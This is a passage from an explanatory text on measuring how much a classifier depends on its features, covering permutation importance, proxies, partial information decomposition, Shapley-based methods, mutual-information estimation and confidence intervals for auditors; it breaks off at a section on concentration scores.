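In that example, the two features are always equal, so the intervention must give the model pairs of values that never occur in the data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, consider this a serious flaw. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the model's output for them may mean very little. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, add that shuffling can produce retired children.

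Hooker and Mentch studied permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the prediction error rises. They simulated data in which the target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had the same weight, but features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, the method ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5, and often above a feature whose true weight was 20% higher than theirs. With linear regression, the ranking was correct.

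A smaller simulation shows why. The target depended only on the first of two strongly correlated features, and a random forest learned it from 200 examples. The forest's predictions followed the first feature where there was data, but depended on both features in the empty regions, where one was high and the other low. Shuffling the second feature moved many points into those regions, so that feature seemed important.

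Hooker and Mentch judge the scores against the function that generated the data, but an auditor wants to know about the trained forest, which does respond to the second feature. The score correctly reflects this, but much of it comes from inputs that the forest may never receive in practice. Whether this matters depends on whether such inputs could turn up, for example because an attacker creates them. The moving company doesn't have this problem, because some men and some women can lift the weights, and some of each can't.

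One remedy is to restrict the randomisation. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a standard bell-curve scale, predict it from the other features, and shuffle only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained. In their example with two strongly correlated features, the new points stayed within the region occupied by the real ones. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the data fit a Gaussian copula, a particular model of how features vary together.

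The restriction removes a useful property of the unrestricted score, which, as Borgonovo and colleagues note, is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. The restricted score measures only the information that no other feature supplies, so like conditional mutual information, it can be zero for a feature that the classifier relies on entirely. Hooker and Mentch also suggest retraining the model without the feature and comparing the errors. This shows whether another model could do without the feature, but not whether this one uses it.

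### Dependence through proxies

Sometimes an auditor wants to measure association rather than use. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, give the example of redlining, where lenders left race out of housing loan decisions but used the applicant's zip code. In a segregated city, the zip code is strongly linked to race, so it serves as a proxy, a feature that stands in for another. Any interventional measure would correctly score the use of race as zero, but the decisions would still depend on race through the zip code.

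To measure this indirect influence, Adler and colleagues remove all traces of a feature from the data. If the feature is race, they adjust every other column so that its values have the same distribution in each racial group, changing the values as little as possible. They then run the existing classifier on the adjusted data and see how much worse it does.

They tried this on artificial data with 6,000 rows in two equal classes. Column A held the row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A. The decision tree they trained used only A and classified every row correctly. When they removed the traces of A, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Removing the traces of B or C lowered it to 53%, although the tree used neither. Shuffling columns, an older method, showed no influence for B or C.

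The two methods also gave different results for a decision tree trained on the adult income data. Shuffling the sex column left almost all the tree's decisions unchanged, but removing the traces of sex from every column changed 13% of them. The true figure could be higher, because Adler and colleagues adjust one column at a time, and several columns together may still reveal a person's sex.

Ordinary mutual information is a simpler check. It works even for a property the classifier never receives, as long as the auditor has a record of it. But a high value doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If men and women in the data have different incomes, even a perfect income classifier's output will share information with gender.

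Interventions can then help find the features that transmit the association. Datta and colleagues randomised each input to the income classifier and measured the effect on the gap between the proportions of men and women predicted to have a high income. Marital status influenced the gap more than sex did. Adler and colleagues object that this approach divides influence among related proxies. In the published ranking of influence on individual decisions, marital status came first, relationship third and sex ninth, although all three contain much of the same information.

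### Choosing between them

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that neither interventional nor observational Shapley values are right in general, and supports this with two experiments. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by their contribution to the predicted risk, then set them to their average values one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the observational one gave credit to features that the model barely used. An applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs the interventional version.

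The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because the model used only some genes from each correlated group, and this ranking also gave credit to the rest. That suits a biologist looking for genes to test, who is interested in the disease rather than in this particular model.

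*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial, but much of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) advises choosing a method according to the question, because the results of different methods have different interpretations.

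| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Would the decision change if someone altered this feature alone? | QII or the cut-wire score; interventional mutual information can miss features that matter only in combination |
| Do the decisions depend on this property, directly or through proxies? | Mutual information as a first check, then the method of Adler and colleagues |
| Which feature transmits an association with a sensitive property? | The change in the association when each feature is randomised |
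| Does this feature supply information to the output that the others don't? | Conditional mutual information or restricted shuffling |

Fragility is how much a classifier's output changes when an input changes, so the first question is usually the relevant one. The second matters when the thing that might change isn't an input. For example, the malware detector of Arp and colleagues had no input for the store an app came from, but it could still depend on the store through the address play.google.com.

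## Features that repeat each other and features that matter only together

Features are redundant when they carry the same information about the output, and synergistic when they carry information about it only together. Ordinary mutual information counts redundant information several times and misses synergistic information, while conditional mutual information misses redundant information and counts synergistic information several times.

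Suppose a malware detector's table has two identical columns because a developer recorded the same permission twice. The value is 1 for half of all apps, and the detector returns it as its output. Either column determines the output, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with it. These scores add up to 2 bits, although the output's entropy is only 1 bit. Each column adds no information once the other is known, so its conditional mutual information given the other is 0. An auditor who looked only at conditional scores would wrongly conclude that the detector needs neither column.

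The opposite happens when the output is the parity of two independent, fair bits. Each input's single score is zero, and its conditional score given the other input is one bit. The conditional scores therefore add up to two bits, although the inputs together give only one bit of information about the output.

| | Each feature alone | Sum | Each given the other | Sum | Both jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
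| Identical columns | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity of two bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Subtracting the joint information from the sum of the single scores can miss redundancy, because synergy can cancel it out. The difference is +1 bit for the identical columns and −1 bit for parity. But suppose A, B and C are independent, fair bits. One feature records A and B, another records A and C, and a classifier sorts inputs into four classes according to the value of A and whether B and C differ. Each feature alone provides 1 bit and together they provide 2, so the difference is zero, even though both features supply A and the other bit requires both of them. Two unrelated features that supply one bit each would also give zero.

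### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition aims to measure redundancy and synergy separately. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, describe its question as who knows what about a target, which here is the classifier's output. For two features, it divides their joint information into four parts: redundant information (R), information unique to each feature (U₁ and U₂), and synergistic information (S). The parts must satisfy

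I(X₁;Ŷ) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Ŷ) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Ŷ) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

These are three equations with four unknowns, so they don't determine the answer. With three features there are 18 parts and seven equations, and with four features there are 166 parts and 15 equations. Researchers therefore have to define one of the parts, usually the redundancy, and the rest follow from the equations.

Williams and Beer, who started the field, defined redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any feature provides about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. Critics objected that two features can provide equal amounts of different information. Suppose the target records two coin flips, and each flip is a feature. Each provides one bit about the target, so their definition gives one bit of redundancy even though the flips are independent. Another published measure gives 0.415 bits for the same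 case, and several give 0.

The choice of definition matters more in some cases than others. If no part can be negative, R is at most the smaller of the two single scores and at least their sum minus the joint information. For the identical columns, both limits are 1 bit. For parity, the upper limit is 0, so the whole bit is synergy. But for two of the three bits in a majority vote, the redundancy could be anywhere from 0 to 0.189 bits and the synergy from 0.123 to 0.311 bits.

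Matthias and colleagues also define vulnerable information as information that at least one of the features lacks, so it could be lost if only some of them remained available. For two features, it equals U₁ + U₂ + S, which is 0 for the identical columns and 1 bit for parity. This measure describes what information would survive in the features, but the trained classifier may not be able to use that information. If the classifier uses only one of the identical columns, it fails when someone alters that column, even though the other still holds the correct value.

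### Whether the axioms can all hold

Researchers have tried to settle on a definition by listing properties that it should have. Matthias and colleagues prove that no definition can have all three of the following, each of which ordinary mutual information has:

- No part is ever negative.
- The parts obey a chain rule. For a target made of two components, the redundancy about the whole equals the redundancy about one component plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known.
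- Relabelling the target, or listing its components in a different order, changes nothing.

The proof uses two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, and their parity P. The target is the pair (X₁, P), and the chain rule lets us calculate the redundancy in two ways.

1. Start with X₁. The bit X₂ carries no information about X₁, so the two features share none. Once we know X₁, it can't tell us anything more about P, so again they share none. The total is 0.

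2. Start with P. Neither bit alone carries information about P, so they share none. Once we know P, either bit determines X₁, so they share all of the information about it. The total is 1 bit.

The target is the same in both calculations, so the redundancy can't be both 0 and 1 bit. Any two of the three properties are compatible, so giving up one is enough to remove the contradiction.

Earlier impossibility proofs relied on the identity property, under which the redundancy of two features about a target made up of those two features equals their mutual information. It was meant to rule out the one bit of redundancy between independent coin flips. Matthias and colleagues show that, with three features, it also conflicts with the requirements on non-negative parts and relabelling. Suppose the third bit is the parity of the other two, and the target consists of all three. Each bit carries 1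 bit of information about a target that contains only 2, so some of the information must overlap. But any two of the bits are independent, so the identity property allows no overlap between any pair.

They consider relabelling the hardest property to give up, because uncertainty shouldn't depend on the names of the outcomes. One published measure, BROJA, has non-negative parts and satisfies the identity property, but it violates the chain rule and works only for two features. Others satisfy the chain rule but allow negative parts. An auditor can use such measures to examine a suspicious pair of features, but should say which definition they used. A full decomposition is impossible for a detector with thousands of features because it would have too many parts.

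### Sharing the joint information

Shapley values avoid this dispute because they only divide the joint information among the features, without separating redundancy from synergy. *Joint Shapley Values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) explains that the idea comes from game theory, where members of a team arrive in random order and each gets the average worth it adds.

Here the members are features, and the worth of a set S is its joint mutual information with the output, I(X_S;Ŷ). What a feature adds on arrival is its conditional mutual information given the features already present. Its share is

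φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × I(Xᵢ;Ŷ|X_S)

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over all sets that don't include feature i. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features arrive before it. Shares are never negative, and they add up to the joint information. With two identical columns, whichever arrives first adds 1 bit and the other adds nothing, so each gets half a bit.

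For a majority vote on three bits, the first bit learned gives 0.189 bits of information about the outcome. The first two bits agree half of the time, which settles the vote, and otherwise the third decides it. Together the first two give 0.5 bits of information, so the second adds 0.311. The third adds the remaining 0.5. For parity, only the last bit learned adds any information.

| Position in the order | Majority vote | Parity |
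|---|---|---|
| First | 0.189 | 0 |
| Second | 0.311 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Each input bit is equally likely to be added in any position, so each gets one third of a bit of information under both classifiers. This corrects the zeros that single-feature scores give for parity. However, the shares are the same for both classifiers even though changing one input bit always reverses parity but reverses a majority vote only half of the time.

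A feature can also get a share because it is associated with the classifier's output, even if the classifier doesn't use it. The moving company's classifier reads only lifting ability, but gender still gets 0.139 bits, the average of the 0.278 bits it adds when it is added first and the zero bits it adds when it is added second. Lifting ability gets 0.861 bits.

Calculating the shares exactly requires the joint information of every possible set of features. Thirty features form more than a billion sets, so in practice researchers estimate the shares by adding the features in randomly sampled orders.

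Harris and colleagues extend Shapley values to sets of features by adding several at once. In one simulation, they measured contributions to the prediction itself, rather than in bits, and filled in unknown features with values from other inputs. The feature x₂ always equaled 1 − x₁, so a model that returns x₁ + x₂ gives the same output for every real input. Each feature still had an average contribution of 0.122, while the pair had 0. For a model that returns x₁ − x₂, each feature again had 0.122, but the pair had 0.098. Only the pair's value distinguishes the model with constant output from the one whose output varies widely.

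### SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply Shapley values to a model's accuracy. Their method, SAGE, defines the worth of a set of features as how much knowing them reduces the model's prediction error. Like observational Shapley values, it fills in the missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones.

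Suppose we measure error by cross-entropy, which averages log(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The ideal classifier returns the true probability of each label, so its error with the features in S is H(Y|X_S), and with no features it is H(Y). The worth of S is therefore

H(Y) − H(Y|X_S) = I(X_S;Y)

For the ideal classifier, each feature's SAGE value is its Shapley share of the information the features carry about the label. This does not hold for any other model, because its error also depends on how far its predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

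SAGE therefore measures something different from I(Xᵢ;Ŷ). In one test, Covert and colleagues took a model that predicts the outcome of a bank's marketing calls and shifted the month in the test data by one. The month's SAGE value dropped sharply, although the model had not changed and still used that feature. This makes SAGE useful for finding corrupted data, but a low value doesn't mean the model has stopped depending on a feature. To measure dependence instead, one can replace the label with an output drawn from the model's own probabilities. The model is then the ideal classifier for this target, and the SAGE values become Shapley shares of I(X_S;Ŷ).

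Covert and colleagues compared SAGE with feature ablation, which retrains the model without one feature. Ablation gives two perfectly correlated features no importance, because each can replace the other. They retrained models on thousands of random sets of features and checked whether the total importance of a set predicted how well its model performed. On images of handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, the correlation was 0.49 for SAGE and −0.45 for ablation. On a breast cancer dataset, it was 0.86 for SAGE and −0.04 for ablation. But scoring each feature by how well it predicts the label on its own did about as well, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.87. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against measuring importance by removing one feature at a time, but only weak evidence that SAGE's Shapley values are worth the extra computation.

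SAGE's practical version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, because the true conditional distribution is hard to sample from. Its results, like interventional Shapley values, therefore reflect the model's use of a feature more than the feature's statistical associations.

### MCIR

Shapley values divide credit among redundant features, but Sengupta and colleagues' method credits a feature only for what it adds to a few related ones. They call the score the mutual correlation impact ratio (MCIR) and compute it for each feature Xᵢ as follows.

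1. Find the features most strongly related to Xᵢ, for example by correlation, and select a small set Z of them. In their experiments, Z usually had between one and five members.

2. Estimate what Xᵢ adds to this set, U = I(Xᵢ;Ŷ|Z).

3. Estimate what Xᵢ and the set carry together, J = I(Xᵢ,Z;Ŷ).

4. Calculate MCIR = 2U / (U + J).

J is never smaller than U, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The score is 0 if the feature adds nothing to the set, and 1 if the feature adds something and the set alone carries no information. For the moving company, where gender and lifting ability are each other's related feature, gender scores 0 and lifting ability scores 2 × 0.722 / (0.722 + 1) = 0.839.

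Because MCIR is a ratio, it doesn't show how much information a feature carries. A feature that provides 0.01 bits scores 1 if its related features provide nothing, so MCIR scores can't serve as shares of a total. Two features that are exact copies both score 0 if each is in the other's set of related features, and Sengupta and colleagues note that statistics alone can't identify the original.

They tested the effect of near-copies in a simulation of household electricity use with four original features. They added slightly noisy copies of the base load, the most important feature, and measured how much the ranking of the four originals changed. On their scale, 0 means no change, 1 means no relation to the old ranking and 2 means a complete reversal.

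| Copies added | MCIR | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 40 | 0.53 | 1.33 |

MCIR was clearly more stable with ten or more copies. But the mutual information between an existing column and a fixed output can't depend on which other columns are in the table. The changes in the last column must come from changes in the model's outputs or from errors in estimation, so the comparison doesn't isolate how the two scores handle redundancy.

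A related simulation is more convincing. It included features that were correlated with the four originals but did not determine the output. MCIR gave these features about 1% of the total credit, while a method that uses Shapley values to divide the output's variance gave them 66%. The Shapley figure is rough because some of the estimated contributions were negative, but Shapley values are designed to share credit among correlated features.

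Results on real data were mixed. In an image classifier that used 2,048 features from inside a network, deleting the 128 features with the highest MCIR lowered accuracy from 96% to 84%, while deleting the 128 with the highest mutual information lowered it to 90%. In models of electricity demand for five regions of Norway, deleting features in order of MCIR reduced performance less than deleting them in order of mutual information in every region. Deletion tests can put MCIR at a disadvantage because it may rank one of several near-copies high and the others low, and the model can still use the others after the first is deleted.

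MCIR can also miss synergy when it selects related features by correlation. The bits of a parity classifier are uncorrelated, so MCIR would not select any bit as related to another, and all would score 0. Sengupta and colleagues confirmed this weakness with an output that depended mostly on the product of two hidden quantities. Three features entered the formula directly, two held the hidden quantities, and 25 were pure noise. On average, MCIR ranked 61% of the three direct features in its top five, while plain mutual information ranked all of them there.

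### Grouping features by source

Suppose a code library adds the same ten strings to every app that includes it. Half of all apps include it, and a malware detector flags exactly those apps. The ten strings give the detector only one piece of evidence, whether the app includes the library. Yet each string gets a Shapley share of 0.1 bits, the same as if the detector relied equally on ten independent pieces of evidence. If the library's next version renames the strings, the detector loses all ten at once.

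Changing one feature at a time may not reveal this either. If the detector flags any app with at least five of the strings, adding or removing one never changes its decision on a real app, so QII is zero for all ten. The detector does withstand the loss of one string, but that is little evidence of how much it depends on the library.

Features that copy each other can be much less reliable as a group than independent features. If ten features each fail on 10% of inputs, independently of one another, five or more fail on only about 0.16% of inputs. If all ten copy one source that fails on 10% of inputs, they all fail on that same 10%.

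An auditor should therefore group features by source, and count each group as a single feature, before measuring how concentrated the classifier's dependence is. A source is anything whose failure or alteration would affect all its features at once, such as a sensor, a code library or a data supplier. The ten strings form one group that carries the whole bit. To measure how much the detector uses this group, the auditor can replace all ten strings with the values from a randomly chosen app, which changes the detector's decision half of the time. Replacing them together also avoids creating apps that contain only part of the library.

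Adding up the columns' individual shares afterwards doesn't give the same result as grouping the columns first. Take a majority vote on three independent bits, with one stored in ten identical columns and the others in one column each. If the columns are grouped by bit, each group gets a share of 1/3 bit. If the twelve columns are added separately, one of the ten copies usually comes first, when it adds the least information. The ten copies then get only 0.212 bits together, while each of the other two columns gets 0.394. The classifier seems to depend mainly on two features, although it gives all three bits equal weight.

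Correlation can help find the groups. Sengupta and colleagues group features whose correlation is at least 0.85. When they compared groups instead of individual features, rankings from small samples agreed better with the full ranking in four of the five Norwegian regions. This suggests that different members of the same group often ranked highly in different samples.

But features can be correlated without sharing a source. In the earlier malware example, features A and B have a correlation of 0.64 only because both track the label, and B lost nearly all its value in other app stores while A kept its own. It is better to check malicious and harmless apps separately. Within each class, A and B are independent, whereas the ten library strings still occur together. This check can only find common failures that already appear in the data. Two features may be independent in every app collected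 so far and still share a source that has never failed, so grouping features also requires knowing where they come from.

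## Estimating mutual information from data

The examples so far have given every probability. An auditor of a real classifier has only a sample of inputs and the classifier's outputs for them, and must estimate the mutual information from these. The estimates can be badly wrong, especially for features with many values, for continuous scores and for conditional mutual information.

### Counting

The simplest method is counting. For a word and a spam filter, the auditor counts the emails in each of the four cells of the table, divides each count by the total, and uses these shares as the probabilities. For a continuous feature, such as file size, the auditor first divides the range into bins. Counting assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the distribution of interest, that the output's probabilities vary little within a bin, and that each bin contains many inputs. The last two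 assumptions conflict, because narrower bins contain fewer inputs.

Estimating mutual information by counting tends to give too high a figure. Suppose a malware detector flags half of all apps regardless of their size, and an auditor sorts 1,000 apps by size into 100 bins of about ten each. By chance, the detector flags seven of the ten apps in one bin and three in another, so size seems to help predict the output. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) gives the same explanation for the upward bias.

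Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives its size. Counting underestimates the entropy of a variable with m possible values by about (m − 1)/(2N) nats, where N is the number of samples. A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms, and equals 1.443 bits. Mutual information is H(X) + H(Ŷ) − H(X,Ŷ). If the feature has r values and the output has s, the pair has rs, so the biases combine to

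[(rs − 1) − (r − 1) − (s − 1)] / (2N) = (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N)

For file size, the bias is 99 × 1 / 2,000 = 0.0495 nats, or 0.071 bits, although file size carries no information. For a useless yes/no feature in the same sample, it is only 0.0007 bits. Estimating by counting therefore favours features with many values, and file size would probably outrank a string that carries 0.05 bits. The bias also adds up across features. A thousand useless yes/no features would appear to carry a total of 0.72 bits, so a detector that depends on a single feature could appear to depend on many.

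Bâ corrects the estimate by subtracting the bias. In a simulated insurance portfolio with three age groups and four claim levels, the true mutual information was 0.0097 nats, and the bias with 100 policyholders was 0.03 nats, about three times as much. Bâ considers the correction unnecessary with 500 or more samples, but in this example the bias at 500 would still be 0.006 nats, more than half of the true value.

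The formula is an approximation that fails when there are too few samples. With 50 apps in 100 bins, it gives a bias of 0.99 nats, but the estimate can't exceed the output's entropy, which is at most 0.69 nats.

### The shuffling test

A shuffling test shows how high a feature would score by chance, and it works with any estimator.

1. Estimate the mutual information between the feature and the recorded outputs.

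2. Shuffle the outputs among the inputs. Each feature value now has a random output, so any remaining association is accidental.

3. Estimate the mutual information again in exactly the same way, with the same bins.

4. Repeat the shuffling several hundred times, and see how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data.

If fewer than 5% of the shuffles score at least as high as the real data, chance is an unlikely explanation for the score. For estimates made by counting, Bâ describes a shortcut based on a classical theorem. If the feature and output are independent, 2N times the estimate in nats follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. By this rule, file size would need to score above 0.089 bits to pass at the 5% level.

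An auditor who tests 1,000 useless features this way should expect about 50 of them to pass. To prevent this, the auditor can record the highest score of any feature in each shuffle and require a feature's unshuffled score to beat 95% of those maximums. Passing still shows only association, because the test, unlike permutation importance, never changes the classifier's inputs.

### Nearest neighbours

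Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replace fixed bins with distances between samples. Each sample is a point with a feature value x and a score y. For each point, their method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in x and in y. It then counts how many points lie within that distance in x alone, n_x, and in y alone, n_y. The estimate in nats is

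ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The estimate is therefore roughly the average of ln(kN / (n_x × n_y)). Take 1,000 points and k = 5. If x and y are unrelated, a region that holds 5 points typically has about 71 within range in each direction, and ln(5,000 / 71²) is about 0. If there are only 20 in each direction, the points lie close to a curve, and the estimate is about ln(12.5) = 2.5 nats.

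The neighbourhoods are automatically smaller where data are plentiful. Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimates for independent variables averaged zero in all their tests, but they could not prove that this always holds. The method assumes that the density of points is roughly constant within each neighbourhood. It also assumes that the variables are continuous, so it isn't directly suited to an output that is a class. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends it to such cases.

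### Neural estimators

A neural estimator trains a second network to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. The best-known, MINE, uses the inequality

I(X;Y) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

where T is the number that the network assigns to a pair. Training adjusts the network to make the right-hand side as large as possible. This assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training succeeds, and that the sample represents both averages well. The average of e^T is a weak point because a few very rare pairs can dominate it, and the sample may contain none of them.

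*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared estimators on data whose true mutual information was known, and found that no estimator was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions and required the least computation. Generative estimators, which train a network to model the data, did best when both the dimension and the mutual information were high, but they needed the most samples.

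For image data, Foresti and colleagues paired pictures from the same class. The two pictures in a pair share only their class, so their true mutual information is 2.3 nats when there are ten equally common classes. The table gives the errors in nats.

| Estimator | Raw images of digits | Photographs reduced to 16 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Kraskov and colleagues | Too slow to finish | 0.00 |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 |
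| MINDE-C (generative) | 0.51 | 0.12 |

The two columns use different pictures, but Foresti and colleagues also report that estimators like MINE failed completely on the raw photographs. They recommend compressing data before estimating, even for neural methods.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports more encouraging results for high dimensions. Its neural estimators recovered 4 bits shared by two 500-dimensional variables, though only ten hidden quantities carried that information. The paper finds little reason to use neural estimators in low dimensions. *NMINE* (2026), however, reports that a neural method beat a nearest-neighbour method in one to eight dimensions when estimating mutual information divided by entropy. Its main experiments used only Gaussian data, which Foresti and colleagues found the easiest to estimate. For one column of a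 table and a class output, it is usually enough to estimate mutual information from counts and check the result with a shuffling test.

### Infinite information

When a classifier outputs a class, the mutual information between a feature and the output cannot exceed the output's entropy, but when it outputs a continuous score, the mutual information can be infinite. Suppose a feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the classifier returns the feature's value as its score. Knowing the feature then determines every decimal place of the score. Each place adds about 3.32 bits and there are infinitely many places, so the mutual information is infinite.

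An auditor can get a finite value for the mutual information by rounding the score down to a multiple of a fixed step, or by adding noise drawn uniformly from a fixed range, but the size of the step or range then determines that value.

| Rounding step or width of noise | Bits after rounding | Bits after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 3.39 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 6.65 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 9.97 |

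The number of decimal places we keep in a score can change which feature seems most important. Suppose a score takes its first decimal place from feature A and all later places from an independent feature B. If we keep one decimal place, A has 3.32 bits of mutual information with the score and B has none. If we keep three, A still has 3.32 bits and B has 6.64. But if the classifier flags every input with a score of at least 0.5, B never affects the decision.

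Leaving the score unrounded doesn't help. If all 1,000 inputs in a sample have different scores and different feature values, the feature appears to determine the score, and counting gives an estimate of log₂(1,000) = 9.97 bits, even if the feature is pure noise.

This problem misled research on how neural networks learn. Several studies reported that the estimated information between a network's input and a hidden layer fell during training, as if the network were discarding irrelevant detail. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the true value in such networks is either infinite or constant. In one of the original experiments, with 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true value was 12 bits throughout training. The estimates fell because training moved inputs of the same class closer together, so more of them landed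 in the same bin. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) adds that other estimators have the same problem, since the width of the noise has the same effect as the size of the bins.

Goldfeld and colleagues make noise part of the network, during both training and use, so that the true information is finite. A digit classifier made 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a little noise, and about 2,200 with five times as much. Estimation still required many samples. For one experiment, their theory called for 4 billion to guarantee an error within 10% of the plotted range, though 4 million were enough in practice. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) instead studies networks whose neurons can take only a few values, so the information can be calculated exactly. An auditor who cares about decisions can avoid the problem by using the predicted class as the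 output.

### How much a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose a method returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. Then, given N samples (at least 50), the bound it returns is, with at least 96% probability, no higher than

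2 ln N + 5 nats

This limit applies however large the true value is. It is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million, and each doubling of the sample adds only 2 bits.

The proof is based on whether values repeat in a sample. If a sample of N values has no repeats, the distribution may have infinitely many possible values, or only a fixed multiple of N², which is enough to make repeats unlikely. In the second case, the entropy is at most 2 ln N plus a constant, and the mutual information can't exceed the entropy. A method that makes no assumptions about the distribution has to allow for this case.

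Pairs of images or texts can share far more information than that. McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for sentences and their translations. They trained one model to predict a text by itself and another to predict it from its partner, then subtracted the second model's average loss from the first's. The difference is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on the mutual information. Certifying 120 bits without assumptions would take at least 10¹⁷ pairs. For shuffled pairs, whose mutual information should be zero, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits, so the errors were larger than the entropy of a two-class output, which is at most 1 bit. They also found a mistake in the proof that had seemed to guarantee MINE's accuracy with a moderate number of samples.

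The information that an image patch or a paragraph carries about a predicted class is well below the limit, but it is still hard to estimate. Almost no two photographs share an identical patch, so counting identical patches would suggest that every patch determines the output. The auditor has to assume that similar patches tend to go with similar outputs, for example by training a second model to predict the classifier's output from the patch alone. Apart from sampling error, the output's entropy minus that model's cross-entropy on new images is never more than the true mutual information. If the second model is poor, the estimate will be too low.

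### Conditioning on many features

Conditional mutual information is harder to estimate because the auditor needs a separate table for each combination of values of the other features. With K combinations, the bias from counting is about K times as large. For a yes/no feature, two classes and 1,000 samples, conditioning on five other yes/no features raises the bias from 0.0007 to 0.023 bits. Twenty such features have more than a million combinations. If they are independent and evenly split, almost every sample has a unique combination. A table with only one sample shows no association, so the estimate drops to about zero, even for a feature that the classifier relies on entirely.

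Nearest-neighbour methods have a similar difficulty, since in many dimensions even the nearest points are far apart. Sengupta and colleagues therefore condition on only a few related features, and so miss synergy such as parity. When conditioning, the auditor must also restrict the shuffling test to shuffle outputs only among inputs with the same values of the conditioning features, because an unrestricted shuffle would destroy those features' association with the output as well.

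An auditor who can run the classifier can estimate QII instead, which is easier. QII is a proportion, so the number of random redraws needed for a given margin of error doesn't depend on the number of features. For the QII of 0.036 that Datta and colleagues found for gender, 1,000 redraws would give a margin of error of about ±0.012.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how far an estimate may be off because the sample is limited. For estimates made by counting, Bâ relies on their approximately normal distribution when the sample is large and the variables are not independent. The interval's width depends on how much pointwise mutual information varies between inputs. In the spam example, a sample of 1,000 emails gives 0.531 ± 0.059 bits. Foresti and colleagues point out that rare events can make this variation large with any estimator.

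*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) assumes only independent samples of variables with finitely many values, and doesn't use the normal approximation. Its basic formula gives about ±0.98 bits for the same 1,000 emails, which is nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. With 100,000 emails it gives ±0.15 bits. The paper also derives a tighter interval from the observed frequencies.

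More recently, Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, constructed intervals for Shapley importance, using a version of SAGE that measures how well the known features predict the model's own output, in squared error instead of bits. The estimate has a bias similar to that of counting. For each set of known features, the method averages the model's output over random values of the unknown ones, and any noise in that average makes the squared error too large. Gnasso therefore splits the random values into two halves, calculates the error from each, and multiplies the two errors instead of squaring one.

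In simulations with 500 samples and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rates for those two fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples didn't fix this. Gnasso recommends scoring such features as a group.

Even a reliable interval can be for the wrong quantity. In another simulation, the model did not use a feature that had a correlation of 0.8 with one it did use. Gnasso's intervals for the unused feature excluded zero in all 60 runs, which is correct for a measure of association. Intervals for the interventional version excluded zero in only 5% of runs.

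## Scoring concentration and deciding when it is excessive

After grouping the features by source and estimating an attribution for each group, an auditor has a list of attributions. Classifiers are easier to compare if the auditor reduces this list to one number that describes how much of the total falls on a few features.

The calculation starts from each feature's share, which is the absolute value of its attribution divided by the sum of all the absolute values. The sign doesn't matter, because a classifier also depends on features that count against a class. Suppose a malware detector has five features with shares of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05.

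### Scores for the same five shares

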